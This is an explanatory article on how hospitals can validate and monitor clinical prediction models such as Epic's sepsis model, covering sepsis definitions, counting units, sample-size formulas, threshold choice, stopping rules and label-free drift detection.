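The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity. The definition with the best AUROC did not have the best AUPRC, and PPV was highest under Sepsis-3 at every threshold. SEP-1 requires a failing organ and at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse. Patients who meet it may be easier to pick out because the model uses many of the same measurements. But they are rarer than patients who meet Sepsis-3, so a larger share of the alerts are false.

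The right definition of sepsis depends on the purpose. To check the vendor's claim, the hospital has to use the vendor's definition. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 under Sepsis-3 at the three health systems that supplied its training data, so Mass General Brigham's 0.89 is a fair comparison, and the 0.94 would have made the model look better than it was. To decide whether the alerts are worth having, the hospital needs the definition that best matches the patients it wants nurses to find. The hospital can test the model under both definitions with little extra work, as long as someone has written down beforehand which one will decide whether the model goes live.

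The definition also sets when sepsis begins, which matters as much as who counts as a case. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centers read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Mass General Brigham's median warning time under Sepsis-3 was 3.4 hours. The two numbers come from different patients, and clinicians reading vignettes in a sepsis survey are probably quicker to suspect sepsis than a doctor on a busy ward. Still, the doctor may already suspect sepsis when an alert comes three hours before the official start.

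Finally, the hospital has to check the code that assigns the labels. Mass General Brigham confirmed its code by reviewing 35 random records. This is a weak check because, at a sepsis rate of 2.9%, 35 random records would contain about one case. Even if all 35 labels were right, the true error rate could be as high as 8%. It would be better to review separate samples of patients the code labeled septic and patients it did not.

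### Counting patients, scores or alerts

In the Harris Health study by Ostermayer and colleagues, the model's measured performance depended heavily on the time window. The two Houston emergency departments had 145,885 encounters in 2023, and version 1 of Epic's model sent alerts in 7,183 of them. The alerts were live, but the calculation would be the same in a silent trial. When an alert counted as correct only if sepsis began within the next six hours, 550 were correct, giving a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6%. Counting sepsis at any time during the stay raised the number of correct alerts to 2,253, sensitivity to 41.5% and PPV to 31.4%.

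Neither sensitivity is quite what it seems. In the six-hour count, the 1,703 patients who had both an alert and sepsis, but not in the right order or not close enough together, moved into the "no sepsis" column. They had sepsis, so they belong among the cases the model failed to catch in time. With all 5,433 cases in the denominator, sensitivity falls to 10.1%. The whole-stay count errs the other way, because it gives credit for alerts that came after sepsis had begun, and half of the 2,253 did. Without those, sensitivity is about 21%. So the same alerts can produce 10%, 15%, 21% or 42%. (The study is also inconsistent on one point. It says that the other half of the alerts came no more than six hours ahead of sepsis, which would be about 1,126 alerts and not 550.)

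At Harris Health, an alert appeared only if the score had reached 6 and somebody had opened the patient's chart. The figures therefore depend on both the model's scores and whether staff opened the charts. A silent trial produces no alerts, so it can only count scores that reach the threshold, and the number of alerts after launch may be lower than that count.

The other decision is whether to count each patient once or judge every score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* did both with 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine in Boston, where version 2 was running silently without local training. For the per-patient analysis, the researchers used each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began and every other patient's highest score in the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, and PPV was 14.5% at a threshold of 25, which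 Epic had recommended for a first evaluation. For the per-prediction analysis, they took the highest score of the past two hours at each hour of the stay and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The AUROC was 0.62 and PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

One patient can show why per-patient and per-score results differ. Suppose a woman's score rises above the threshold 20 hours before she develops sepsis and stays there. At one score every 15 minutes, that makes 80 high scores. The model was right if the hospital counts per patient. If it counts per score with a four-hour limit, only the last 16 scores were right, and the other 64 were false alarms because they came too early.

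The per-patient method, by contrast, makes models look too good. At Tufts, patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so most of them had little time to set off a false alarm. If a patient set off false alarms two days before developing sepsis, the per-patient count excluded those too, because they fell outside the eight-hour window.

Tufts' figure of 0.62 was also low because the researchers calculated an AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so the model had to rank patients who had been in the hospital for the same length of time. Pooling all hours produces a higher AUROC because sepsis is most common early in a stay (72% of the cases came within 12 hours), and so are high scores. Pooling may partly explain why Mass General Brigham, which also used an eight-hour limit, found a per-prediction AUROC of 0.84, though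 training the model locally probably helped too.

The choice of patients can matter as much as the choice of unit. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 374 of those 135,163 visits involved sepsis. A model can easily tell a septic patient from someone with a sprained ankle. When only patients admitted from the emergency department were counted, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. If the hospital plans to send alerts only to ward nurses, it should leave patients who never reached a ward out of the test.

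The most useful unit for deciding whether to launch is the alert as staff would receive it. Because the silent trial stores every score, the hospital can later apply its planned rules to those scores, including any rule that mutes repeat alerts, and count the alerts that would have reached a nurse. Muting can worsen performance. When the Tufts researchers simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the per-prediction AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been right.

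### Scores that follow the doctor

The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, so an evaluation could credit the model with detecting sepsis that a doctor already suspected. An order for a blood culture can likewise raise the score of any model that uses orders as inputs.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, devised a way to remove this credit and tested it on version 1 at the University of Michigan, using 77,582 hospital stays with 3,766 sepsis cases. They recorded when each patient met the definition of sepsis and when staff first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (which measures a sign of poor circulation), any of which suggests that staff suspected sepsis. For each of three cut-off times, they discarded all later scores and gave each stay the highest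 score that remained.

| Scores kept | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the definition and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, an order came before the patient met the definition, so the usual evaluation, in the second row, includes many scores from patients whom a doctor already suspected of having sepsis. Blood culture orders had the largest effect. When the researchers excluded only the scores that followed a culture order, the AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.61 when they excluded only those that followed an order for fluids.

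Some of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 occurs because less information is available about a patient early in a stay, so any model will do worse. Kamran and colleagues measured this effect with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. A loss of 0.09 therefore seems to come from predicting earlier, and the remaining 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much of the Epic model's AUROC came from the doctors' own orders. The AUROC could be below 0.5 even if higher scores did indicate higher risk, because sepsis patients may have contributed only the few hours before the first order, while patients who never had such an order contributed their whole stay and so had more chances to reach a high maximum score.

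Wong and colleagues found that version 2 holds up much better at their four health systems, but the result at Mass General Brigham is harder to interpret. Under Sepsis-3, dropping the scores that came after an order for cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUROC, while dropping those that came after the first lactate order cut it from 0.89 to 0.75. The researchers concluded that performance before clinicians recognized sepsis was not significantly worse. That seems too generous. In their version of Sepsis-3, sepsis begins when staff take a culture or give antibiotics, so the main analysis had already excluded scores after about that moment. The first two checks therefore had little left to remove, and only the lactate check could remove earlier scores. At Michigan, lactate was the first of the four orders in 47% of stays.

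However, the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the lactate check. AUPRC depends on how common sepsis is, so the most likely reason is that the check also changed which encounters were compared. A hospital that repeats this analysis should report how many cases and non-cases remain at each step. Otherwise, it won't be able to tell whether a change in AUPRC comes from the model's performance or from the mix of encounters.

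This method can end the useful period too early, because doctors also order antibiotics before surgery and fluids for dehydration when nobody suspects sepsis. The model's true performance probably lies between the values in the second and third rows of the table, and a hospital can report both.

### How many patients the trial needs

Testing a model on too few patients can give misleading results. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 validations of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across the validations. Many of these tests would have led a hospital to conclude wrongly that the model was miscalibrated.

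Their remedy is to decide how precise each result has to be and work backwards to the number of patients. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors (SE) to each side of an estimate. Write *r* for the event rate and *N* for the number of patients. For the O/E ratio, the calculation uses the standard error of its logarithm:

*N* = (1 − *r*) / (*r* × SE²).

Suppose 4% of patients have sepsis (*r* = 0.04), the true ratio is 1, and the hospital wants a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 1.25. The logarithm of 1.25 is 0.223, so the standard error (SE) of the log ratio must be 0.223 / 1.96 = 0.114. The hospital then needs *N* = 0.96 / (0.04 × 0.114²), or about 1,850 patients, 74 of them with sepsis.

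Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, add formulas for measures that depend on a threshold. For sensitivity,

*N* = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (SE² × *r*).

To measure a sensitivity of 60% to within 5 percentage points, SE has to be 0.05 / 1.96 = 0.0255. Then 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.0255² gives 369 sepsis cases, and at a rate of 4% it takes about 9,200 patients to find them. For PPV,

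*N* = PPV² × (1 − PPV) / (SE² × *r* × sensitivity).

The AUROC, written *C* here, has a longer formula, which a computer solves by trying values of *N*:

SE² = *C*(1 − *C*) × [1 + (*N*/2 − 1) × ((1 − *C*)/(2 − *C*) + *C*/(1 + *C*))] / (*N*² × *r* × (1 − *r*)).

For the calibration slope, let *p* be each patient's predicted risk and *L* its log-odds. If the model is well calibrated,

*N* = *A* / (SE² × (*A* × *B* − *D*²)),

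where *A* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), *B* the average of *L*² × *p*(1 − *p*), and *D* the average of *L* × *p*(1 − *p*). The more the predicted risks vary between patients, the fewer patients the hospital needs. The table applies all five formulas to a model like the one in the first section's example, with an event rate of 4%.

| Measure and assumed value | Precision | Sepsis cases | Patients |
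|---|---|---|---|
| O/E ratio of 1 | 0.8 to 1.25 | 74 | 1,850 |
| AUROC of 0.80 | ± 0.05 | 78 | 1,960 |
| Calibration slope of 1 | ± 0.15 | about 150 | about 3,800 |
| PPV of 13% | ± 2 points | 229 | 5,700 |
| Sensitivity of 60% | ± 5 points | 369 | 9,200 |

(The row for the slope assumes that the log-odds follow a bell curve among cases and another among non-cases, which Riley and colleagues recommend only as a last resort. A hospital that has a few weeks of scores should use their actual distribution.)

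The hospital needs the largest of the sample sizes calculated for the different measures. In Riley and colleagues' example, a model for patients with covid-19, 43% deteriorated, and the calibration slope required the most patients, 949. When the event is rare, sensitivity requires the most, because it is calculated only from patients who have the event. A hospital with 10,000 adult stays a year would need 11 months to reach the required sample size. If 5% of the records will lack a label or a score, it should plan for 9,700 patients.

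An older rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients who have the event and 100 who don't. If 4% of patients have the event, that takes 2,500 patients, and if the observed sensitivity is 60%, the true value could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. *External validation of clinical prediction models* tested the rule by simulation with a model for blood clots in the leg. With 100 events, the interval for the AUROC was 0.09 wide, which is acceptable, but the interval for the calibration slope was 0.46 wide. A hospital that follows the rule can therefore measure fairly well how the model ranks patients, but it will learn rather little about whether the predicted risks are accurate.

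A stay with 384 scores still counts as one patient, and because those scores resemble each other, they add much less information than 384 scores from different people. Mass General Brigham therefore resampled whole encounters rather than single scores when it calculated its confidence intervals, and a hospital that analyses every score has to do the same.

A small hospital may not see 9,200 patients in a reasonable time. It can instead use the formula to calculate how precisely it can measure sensitivity with the patients it has. With 3,000 stays and 120 cases, it can measure sensitivity to within about 9 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish a sensitivity of 60% from one of 40%, which is sufficient for some decisions.

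Imaging departments can also save effort by choosing which old scans to test. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, suggest a local test set with extra positive cases, which experts label with the help of pathology results or later scans. If the chosen cases are typical, the hospital can calculate sensitivity and specificity directly from this set. The extra cases make the finding artificially common, so to get PPV the hospital has to put its real event rate into the formula from the first section.

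### Choosing the threshold

The hospital can use the scores and labels to work out how each threshold would have performed. A vendor's suggested threshold is only a starting point, since the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 at the four health systems that tested version 2.

At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 caught 82.4% of sepsis cases and flagged 21.2% of all encounters. Over the 168-day trial, that workload averaged about 250 flagged patients a day across the nine hospitals, of whom 29 had sepsis. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the equivalent threshold was 18, which caught 69.4% of sepsis cases but flagged more than a third of these patients.

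The researchers found both thresholds with Youden's method, which in its usual form picks the point where the sum of sensitivity and specificity is highest. This gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. Because there were 33 patients without sepsis for every patient with it, the method accepts up to 33 more false alarms to catch one more case. A hospital might accept that tradeoff, but it should know that it is making it. Whittle and colleagues add that a threshold chosen by a purely statistical rule would differ in another sample of the same patients.

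*Net benefit* puts the price in the open. The hospital first asks clinicians, and ideally patients, how many false alarms they would accept to find one more case. If the answer is 19, one false alarm costs a nineteenth of a case. In general,

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × *p* / (1 − *p*)) / *N*,

where *p* is the risk at which an alert is just worth answering. Nineteen false alarms per case correspond to a *p* of 5%, nine to 10%, and four to 20%.

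The table uses the first section's example of 10,000 stays and 400 sepsis cases, treated here as one year's patients. The low threshold comes from that example, and the other two are invented. The last three columns give the net benefit per 10,000 stays, which is the number of cases found minus a penalty for false alarms.

| Threshold | Flagged per day | Cases caught | PPV | 19 false alarms per case | 9 per case | 4 per case |
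|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.1 | 240 | 13% | 154 | 59 | −168 |
| Middle | 2.5 | 180 | 20% | 142 | 100 | 0 |
| High | 1.1 | 120 | 30% | 105 | 89 | 50 |

The low threshold is best if staff would accept 19 false alarms per case, the middle one if they would accept nine, and the high one if they would accept four. A negative number means the hospital would do better with no alerts. Flagging every patient is worse than using any of the three thresholds at every false-alarm limit in the table.

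Workload then limits which threshold the hospital can choose. If the rapid response team can see only three extra patients a day, the hospital can't use the low threshold, whatever its net benefit, because the team would start to skip alerts. The hospital can add staff, or use the middle threshold and catch 60 fewer cases. It can also set different thresholds for different places or people. Ostermayer and colleagues suggest testing separate ones for nurses and doctors.

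The standard graph of net benefit, the *decision curve*, uses *p* both to set the weight given to a false alarm and as the cut-off on the model's output. This is right if the output is a calibrated probability, but Epic's score is not one, since a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. For such a score, the hospital should calculate the net benefit of each cut-off separately for each weight, as the table does. Mass General Brigham's decision curves showed a benefit only at low values of *p*, where false alarms are given little weight. Consistent with this, PPV never rose above 50% at any threshold.

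Net benefit is an estimate as well and needs enough patients. Its sample-size formula is usually written for *standardized net benefit*, which is net benefit divided by *r*, so that a perfect model scores 1:

*N* = [*S*(1 − *S*)/*r* + *w*² × *F*(1 − *F*)/(1 − *r*) + *w*² × *F*² / (*r*(1 − *r*))] / SE²,

where *S* is sensitivity, *F* is the false-positive rate (1 − specificity), and *w* = ((1 − *r*)/*r*) × (*p*/(1 − *p*)). For the low threshold at a price of 19, the standardized net benefit is 0.39, and it takes about 2,900 patients to measure it to within 0.1. It is also wise to choose the threshold on the first part of the trial and measure its performance on the rest. A threshold that looks best in one set of patients usually owes some of that to luck.

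### Writing down what would stop the launch

Almost any result can start to look acceptable to a hospital that has signed a contract and spent a year preparing. Agreeing on a written stopping rule before anyone sees the results makes it harder to excuse a poor one. The Toronto team's clinical experts, for example, chose a target of 90% sensitivity because they considered a missed obstruction particularly harmful. Such a target helps to set the threshold, but a stopping rule also has to include what happens if the model misses the target.

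The hospital in the example might require the model to catch at least half of all sepsis cases before any clinician has ordered a culture, antibiotics or a lactate test, while flagging no more than six stays a day. This rule specifies the unit, the time window, the treatment of late scores and the workload. "All sepsis cases" should include those the vendor recommends excluding, which were 30% of the total at Michigan.

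The rule should refer to the confidence interval as well as the estimate. With 369 cases, an observed sensitivity of 60% has an interval of 55% to 65%, so the model passes. At 40%, the interval is 35% to 45%, and it fails. At 52%, the interval is 47% to 57%, and the result is inconclusive. The hospital should decide in advance what to do in that case, such as extending the trial once by a fixed number of months. Checking the results every week and stopping as soon as they are good enough would let too many poor models through.

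A minimum PPV is easier to defend if the hospital bases it on its own staffing and how many false alarms it will accept. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a PPV of 60% might be a sensible balance between finding cases and tiring out the staff. But no version of Epic's sepsis model has come close to that at a threshold that also caught most cases, so a hospital that insisted on 60% would probably have no sepsis alerts.

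An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the model works badly. At Tufts, with a threshold of 25, the model wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of sepsis-free patients under 34, but 32% of sepsis-free patients over 69. Its AUROC was 0.87 in the younger group and 0.75 in the older one. A ward for elderly patients would have a much higher rate of false alerts than the hospital-wide figures suggest, so the rule might set a separate limit for the wards that will receive the most alerts.

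Someone also needs the authority to apply the rule. Awais and Rehman recommend naming in advance who owns the model locally, who reviews its performance, and who can pause it or take it out of use. They also point out that a hospital can always test a model on its own and can often adjust the threshold, depending on the product, but retraining or modifying the model will almost always require the vendor and a regulatory review. If the trial shows that no threshold is good enough, the hospital can only negotiate with the vendor or leave the model switched off.

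## Warning signs before outcomes are known

Once a model is in use, a hospital has to wait to find out whether the model's predictions were correct. Staff often determine whether a patient had sepsis only after discharge, and some cancers that a breast-screening model misses are found years later. The model's inputs, scores and alerts are available from the first day. They don't include the outcome, but a hospital that monitors them can catch some failures within days.

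### Missing and recoded inputs

Sometimes a model doesn't run at all. PACS-AI is an open platform for running imaging models, installed at six Canadian sites. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports that three models that read heart angiograms at the Montreal Heart Institute received 607 jobs in June and July 2026, and that 92 of the jobs failed. All 92 failed because the patient's study contained no images of the type the model needed. The platform records a reason for each job that does not run. Without that record, a failed job can look the same as a scan with no findings.

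When the health record data that a model reads goes wrong, the model is more likely to keep running than to stop. If the laboratory starts reporting creatinine in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre, every creatinine value rises 88-fold. If the laboratory renames its lactate test, the software may no longer find the results and may treat every patient as untested. The hospital can keep running the silent trial's checks for missing and out-of-range values, and add a check for new codes. It should run these checks separately for each ward, because a change on one ward, such as a new form, hardly moves the hospital's average.

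Averages also hide single absurd values. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) treats these as a separate kind of failure because one extreme laboratory result can produce a confident but wrong prediction for one patient. The remedy is to check that the values in each record fall within a plausible range.

Checking many inputs produces many false alarms. Epic's second sepsis model has 66 inputs, so a weekly check with a 5% false-alarm rate per input would raise about three false alarms a week. At 0.1% per input, it would raise about one every 15 weeks.

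### Counting alerts

The number of alerts is even easier to watch. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes *control charts*, a standard tool of statistical quality control. A control chart plots a figure over time between limits that mark its normal range, and a value outside the limits calls for an investigation. If the model normally flags a share *p* of patients, the customary limits for a month with *n* patients are

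*p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

Such a chart can reveal a problem like the one researchers found when they tested Mia, a breast-screening AI from Kheiron Medical Technologies, in Scotland. They ran it on past mammograms from 55,916 screening visits in the Grampian region. Nobody had evaluated it before on the model of X-ray machine used there. At the vendor's preset threshold, the AI would have recalled 48.3% of women for further tests, while the existing service recalled 5.0%. Its AUROC was 0.95, so it ranked the women well and the problem was the threshold.

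The vendor fitted a new threshold to local images, and the researchers plotted the AI's monthly recall rate. On four of the five machines, the rate jumped from 8–13% to 24–39%. The AI had not changed, but the researchers found from the image headers (the technical data stored with each image) that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the X-ray machine's software. With a separate threshold for each software version, the AI recalled 13.0% of women and still flagged 91.4% of the cancers that screening had detected.

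If the AI's normal flag rate was 11%, the chart's upper limit for a month with 332 women would be 16.2%. In the month with the lowest rate after the upgrade, the AI flagged 79 of 332 women, or 23.8%. A chart would therefore have shown the problem within about a month, whereas cancers missed at screening can take up to three years to surface. The first human reader's recall rate stayed in roughly the same range throughout, so a change in the women being screened is unlikely to explain the increase.

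Hospitals' patients changed during the pandemic. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model as COVID-19 arrived, counting at most one per patient per day. Each row of the table shows a weekly average.

| Week starting, in days from first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
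|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

Between the first row and the fifth, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had fewer of their healthier patients, but that explains only part of the increase in alerts as a share of patients. Even if none of the 3,525 absent patients would have set off an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have had 953 alerts, or 14%. The rest of the increase could mean that the patients were sicker, or that the model gave high scores to COVID-19 patients who did not have sepsis. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so nobody can tell which from these figures.

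It also matters which figure the hospital plots. With limits three standard deviations either side of the average for the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert would have crossed its limit of 10.3% in the week starting on day 7. The number of alerts would have crossed its own limit, about 1,050, only in the week starting on day 21, because the wards were emptying. (These are totals for 24 hospitals. A single hospital's figures would vary more from week to week, and its limits would have to be wider.)

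The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported too many of them. That was a sensible reason whether or not the alerts were accurate. Complaints are useful but hard to quantify. In Montreal, clinicians rated 14.9% of the reports from the angiogram models, and 78.1% of their ratings were positive. Kadoury and colleagues warn against treating this second percentage as an unbiased estimate of accuracy, because clinicians review flagged and disputed cases more often than others.

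### Comparing two sets of scores

An alert count changes only when scores cross the threshold, so it can miss a change among scores below the threshold. To catch this, the hospital can compare all of last month's scores with all of this month's. The simplest measure is the difference between the two averages, but it misses a change in which low scores fall and high scores rise by the same amount.

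*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) picks up such changes too. It starts from a measure of similarity between two scores, *x* and *y*:

*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−(*x* − *y*)² / (2*h*²)).

This equals 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width *h* determines how quickly it falls, and a common choice is the median distance between scores. Then

MMD² = average *k* within the old scores + average *k* within the new scores − 2 × average *k* between old and new scores.

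If the old scores are 10, 20 and 30, the new scores are 20, 40 and 60, and *h* = 20, the average similarity is 0.86 within the old scores, 0.63 within the new scores and 0.56 between the two sets. The first two averages include each score's similarity to itself. MMD² is then about 0.36, compared with 0 for two identical sets.

Whether 0.36 is large depends on how much the distance varies by chance, which a *permutation test* can measure. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) compared 200 old cases with 200 new ones in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of chest X-ray models. They pooled all 400 cases, made 999 random splits into two groups of 200, and calculated the distance between the groups each time. If *b* of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the one between the old and new cases, the *p*-value is (1 + *b*) / 1,000. With *b* = 4 it is 0.005, so chance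 alone would rarely produce such a distance.

The shuffling assumes that the cases are independent, so a hospital should enter only one score per stay.

The test is weak on small samples. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) artificially raised the share of men in samples drawn from 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario. With 500 images, the *p*-value never fell below 0.1. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once the increase reached 40%. A small department may need months to take 4,000 X-rays. The test's sensitivity also varied with the age of the added patients, for reasons the researchers could not explain. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but did not detect an increase in patients aged 65 and over until it reached 30%.

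For scans, the hospital can also monitor the image headers. In Scotland, these would have shown the date of each upgrade. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes CheXstray, a system that combines header data, the model's predicted probabilities and a compressed version of each image into a single measure of drift.

### Changes that do no harm

A two-sample test can show that the data changed, but not that the predictions got worse. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) criticizes tests on inputs because they don't account for the model's performance and can be too sensitive.

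A neural network turns an image into a long list of internal numbers, and its last layer turns those into predictions. Badea and colleagues compared a monitor of the internal numbers with a monitor of the predictions. They artificially altered the internal numbers in ways that left every prediction the same to at least 13 decimal places. The monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, and the monitor of the predictions raised none. When they altered the images themselves, with changes such as blur, noise and rotation, the monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the monitor of the predictions in 52%.

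Access to the internal numbers would therefore not have made the alarms a better guide to harm in general. The size of the shift in the average predicted probability was the best guide to changes in the Brier score (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome). It predicted those changes with less than half the error of a guess based on the average harm from other kinds of image change. It did worse than that guess at predicting losses in AUROC. This makes sense because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and adding the same amount to every score shifts the average without changing the order. The two main models were weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71 on these images, but the artificial change gave the same result with two better models.

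In the Ontario study, MMD detected the arrival of COVID-19 in the X-rays after some delay, while the model's average AUROC across 14 findings hardly changed. Performance on individual findings may have changed more than that average, as it did in the same researchers' artificial tests.

A model can also get worse after a change that nobody expects to matter, such as doctors ordering a test more or less often. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, built a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks and applied MMD to its outputs, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. When two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage, the outputs did not shift. They did shift at another hospital, where doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests, BNP (for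 heart failure) and D-dimer (for clots). The AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease, and after the BNP change it fell by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system. The exact size of these drops is uncertain, because the margins of error come from training the model five times and leave out chance differences between patients. Counting missing values would have revealed the change in test ordering, which a hospital watching only for new equipment would have overlooked.

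### Adding up the scores

An alarm does not say how good the model is now. For that, the hospital can calculate a *label-free estimate*, an estimate of accuracy that uses no current outcomes. The easiest one uses sums of predicted risks, like the predicted number in the O/E ratio:

estimated PPV = sum of the risks of flagged patients / number of flagged patients,

estimated sensitivity = sum of the risks of flagged patients / sum of the risks of all patients.

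Suppose the model flags 1,872 of 10,000 stays, with an average predicted risk of 13%, and the other 8,128 have an average predicted risk of 2%. The risks add up to 243 expected events among the flagged stays and 163 among the rest, so the estimated PPV is 13% and the estimated sensitivity is 60% (243 of 406).

This estimate assumes that the predicted risks are calibrated for the current patients. Most patients are in the unflagged group, so even a small error in their predicted risk can substantially change the estimated sensitivity. If their true risk is 3% instead of 2%, the model misses 244 cases and its sensitivity is 50% rather than 60%.

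A score such as Epic's is not a probability, so the hospital first needs to convert it into one. It can use the silent trial to find what share of patients in each score band had sepsis. It should not rely on a calibration from elsewhere. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang (2026) tested chest X-ray models on data from other hospital systems, where their AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.13. Zhang also tried *temperature scaling*, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant to make its probabilities more realistic. A constant fitted on the original hospital's data hardly changed calibration and made the models more confident in their wrong predictions.

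### Counting confident predictions

*Average thresholded confidence* can estimate accuracy even if the model's confidence scores are not exact probabilities. If the model classified 900 of 1,000 old, labelled scans correctly, the hospital sets a cut-off that 900 of the scans' confidence scores exceed, say 0.71. If 850 of the next 1,000 scans score above 0.71, the estimated accuracy is 85%. The scans above the cut-off need not be the ones classified correctly, because the method assumes only that the two shares will still match after the data change.

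This works poorly for rare conditions, because a single cut-off for all patients mostly reflects those without the disease. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), by Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, presents MOVAL, a free tool that adjusts the confidence separately for each answer the model can give. A sepsis model would get one adjustment for flagged patients and another for the rest. MOVAL then averages several such estimators. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true performance on three classification tasks, in percentage points (hundredths for AUROC).

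| Measure | Best earlier method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| AUROC | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| Sensitivity | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| PPV | 27.3 | 24.1 |

MOVAL did better on every measure, but the errors in the last two rows, the ones a hospital cares about, are very large. If the estimated PPV is 30%, a typical error would mean the true PPV is about 6% or 54%. When the condition is very rare or its frequency has changed, Li and colleagues advise treating the PPV estimate as only a rough guide and confirming it with a modest number of labels.

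The averages may be too pessimistic for a model with a yes-or-no answer. Two of the three tasks used artificially corrupted everyday photographs, with 10 categories in one task and 100 in the other, some of them rare in training. The medical task was to sort skin lesions into seven types on images from seven outside collections. On that task, the model's raw average confidence differed from its true accuracy by 20.8 points, and MOVAL's estimate differed by 3.9. But accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model detects rare conditions such as sepsis.

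MOVAL needs around 60 labelled old cases per category and the model's numerical outputs, but not its weights. It assumes that people label cases as before, that the patients are similar, and that the model's confidence is still related to its correctness in the same way. Its developers designed it for changes of scanner or imaging protocol, and they suggest that strong disagreement between its different measures of confidence may be a sign of something more serious. Comparing these measures is less useful for a sepsis model, because it outputs a single number and most of the measures would only rescale it.

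### Reweighting old cases

If the patients have changed, the hospital can make its old labelled cases resemble the new ones. This is *importance weighting*. Each old case gets the weight

*w* = share of such patients now / share of such patients then.

Suppose the silent trial covered 10,000 stays, 1,000 of them by cancer patients. The model flagged 372 of the cancer stays, 60 correctly, and 1,500 of the other stays, 180 correctly, so PPV was 240 out of 1,872, or 13%. A new ward then raises cancer patients' share of stays from 10% to 25%. To estimate the new PPV, the hospital weights each cancer stay from the trial by 2.5 and each other stay by 0.83. This gives 2,180 alerts, 300 of them correct, for an estimated PPV of 14%. Nurses get 16% more alerts, and about the same share are correct.

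As *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, the method assumes a case-mix shift with no outcome shift. The old data must also include every kind of patient who now arrives. Reweighting records from 2019, for example, could not have made them represent COVID-19 patients. Large weights also make the estimate less precise. The square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares, gives the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative, here 8,000 instead of 10,000. With dozens of inputs, the weights vary more and that number can become very small.

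The same 2,180 alerts could have another explanation. Perhaps sepsis has become more common, while patients with and without it look the way they always did. Guan and colleagues call this *label shift*, and it is a kind of outcome shift, because a patient with a given chart is now more likely to be septic. Sensitivity then stays at 60% and the false-positive rate at 17%, and the hospital can calculate the new event rate from the share of patients flagged, 21.8%:

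*r* = (0.218 − 0.17) / (0.60 − 0.17) = 11%.

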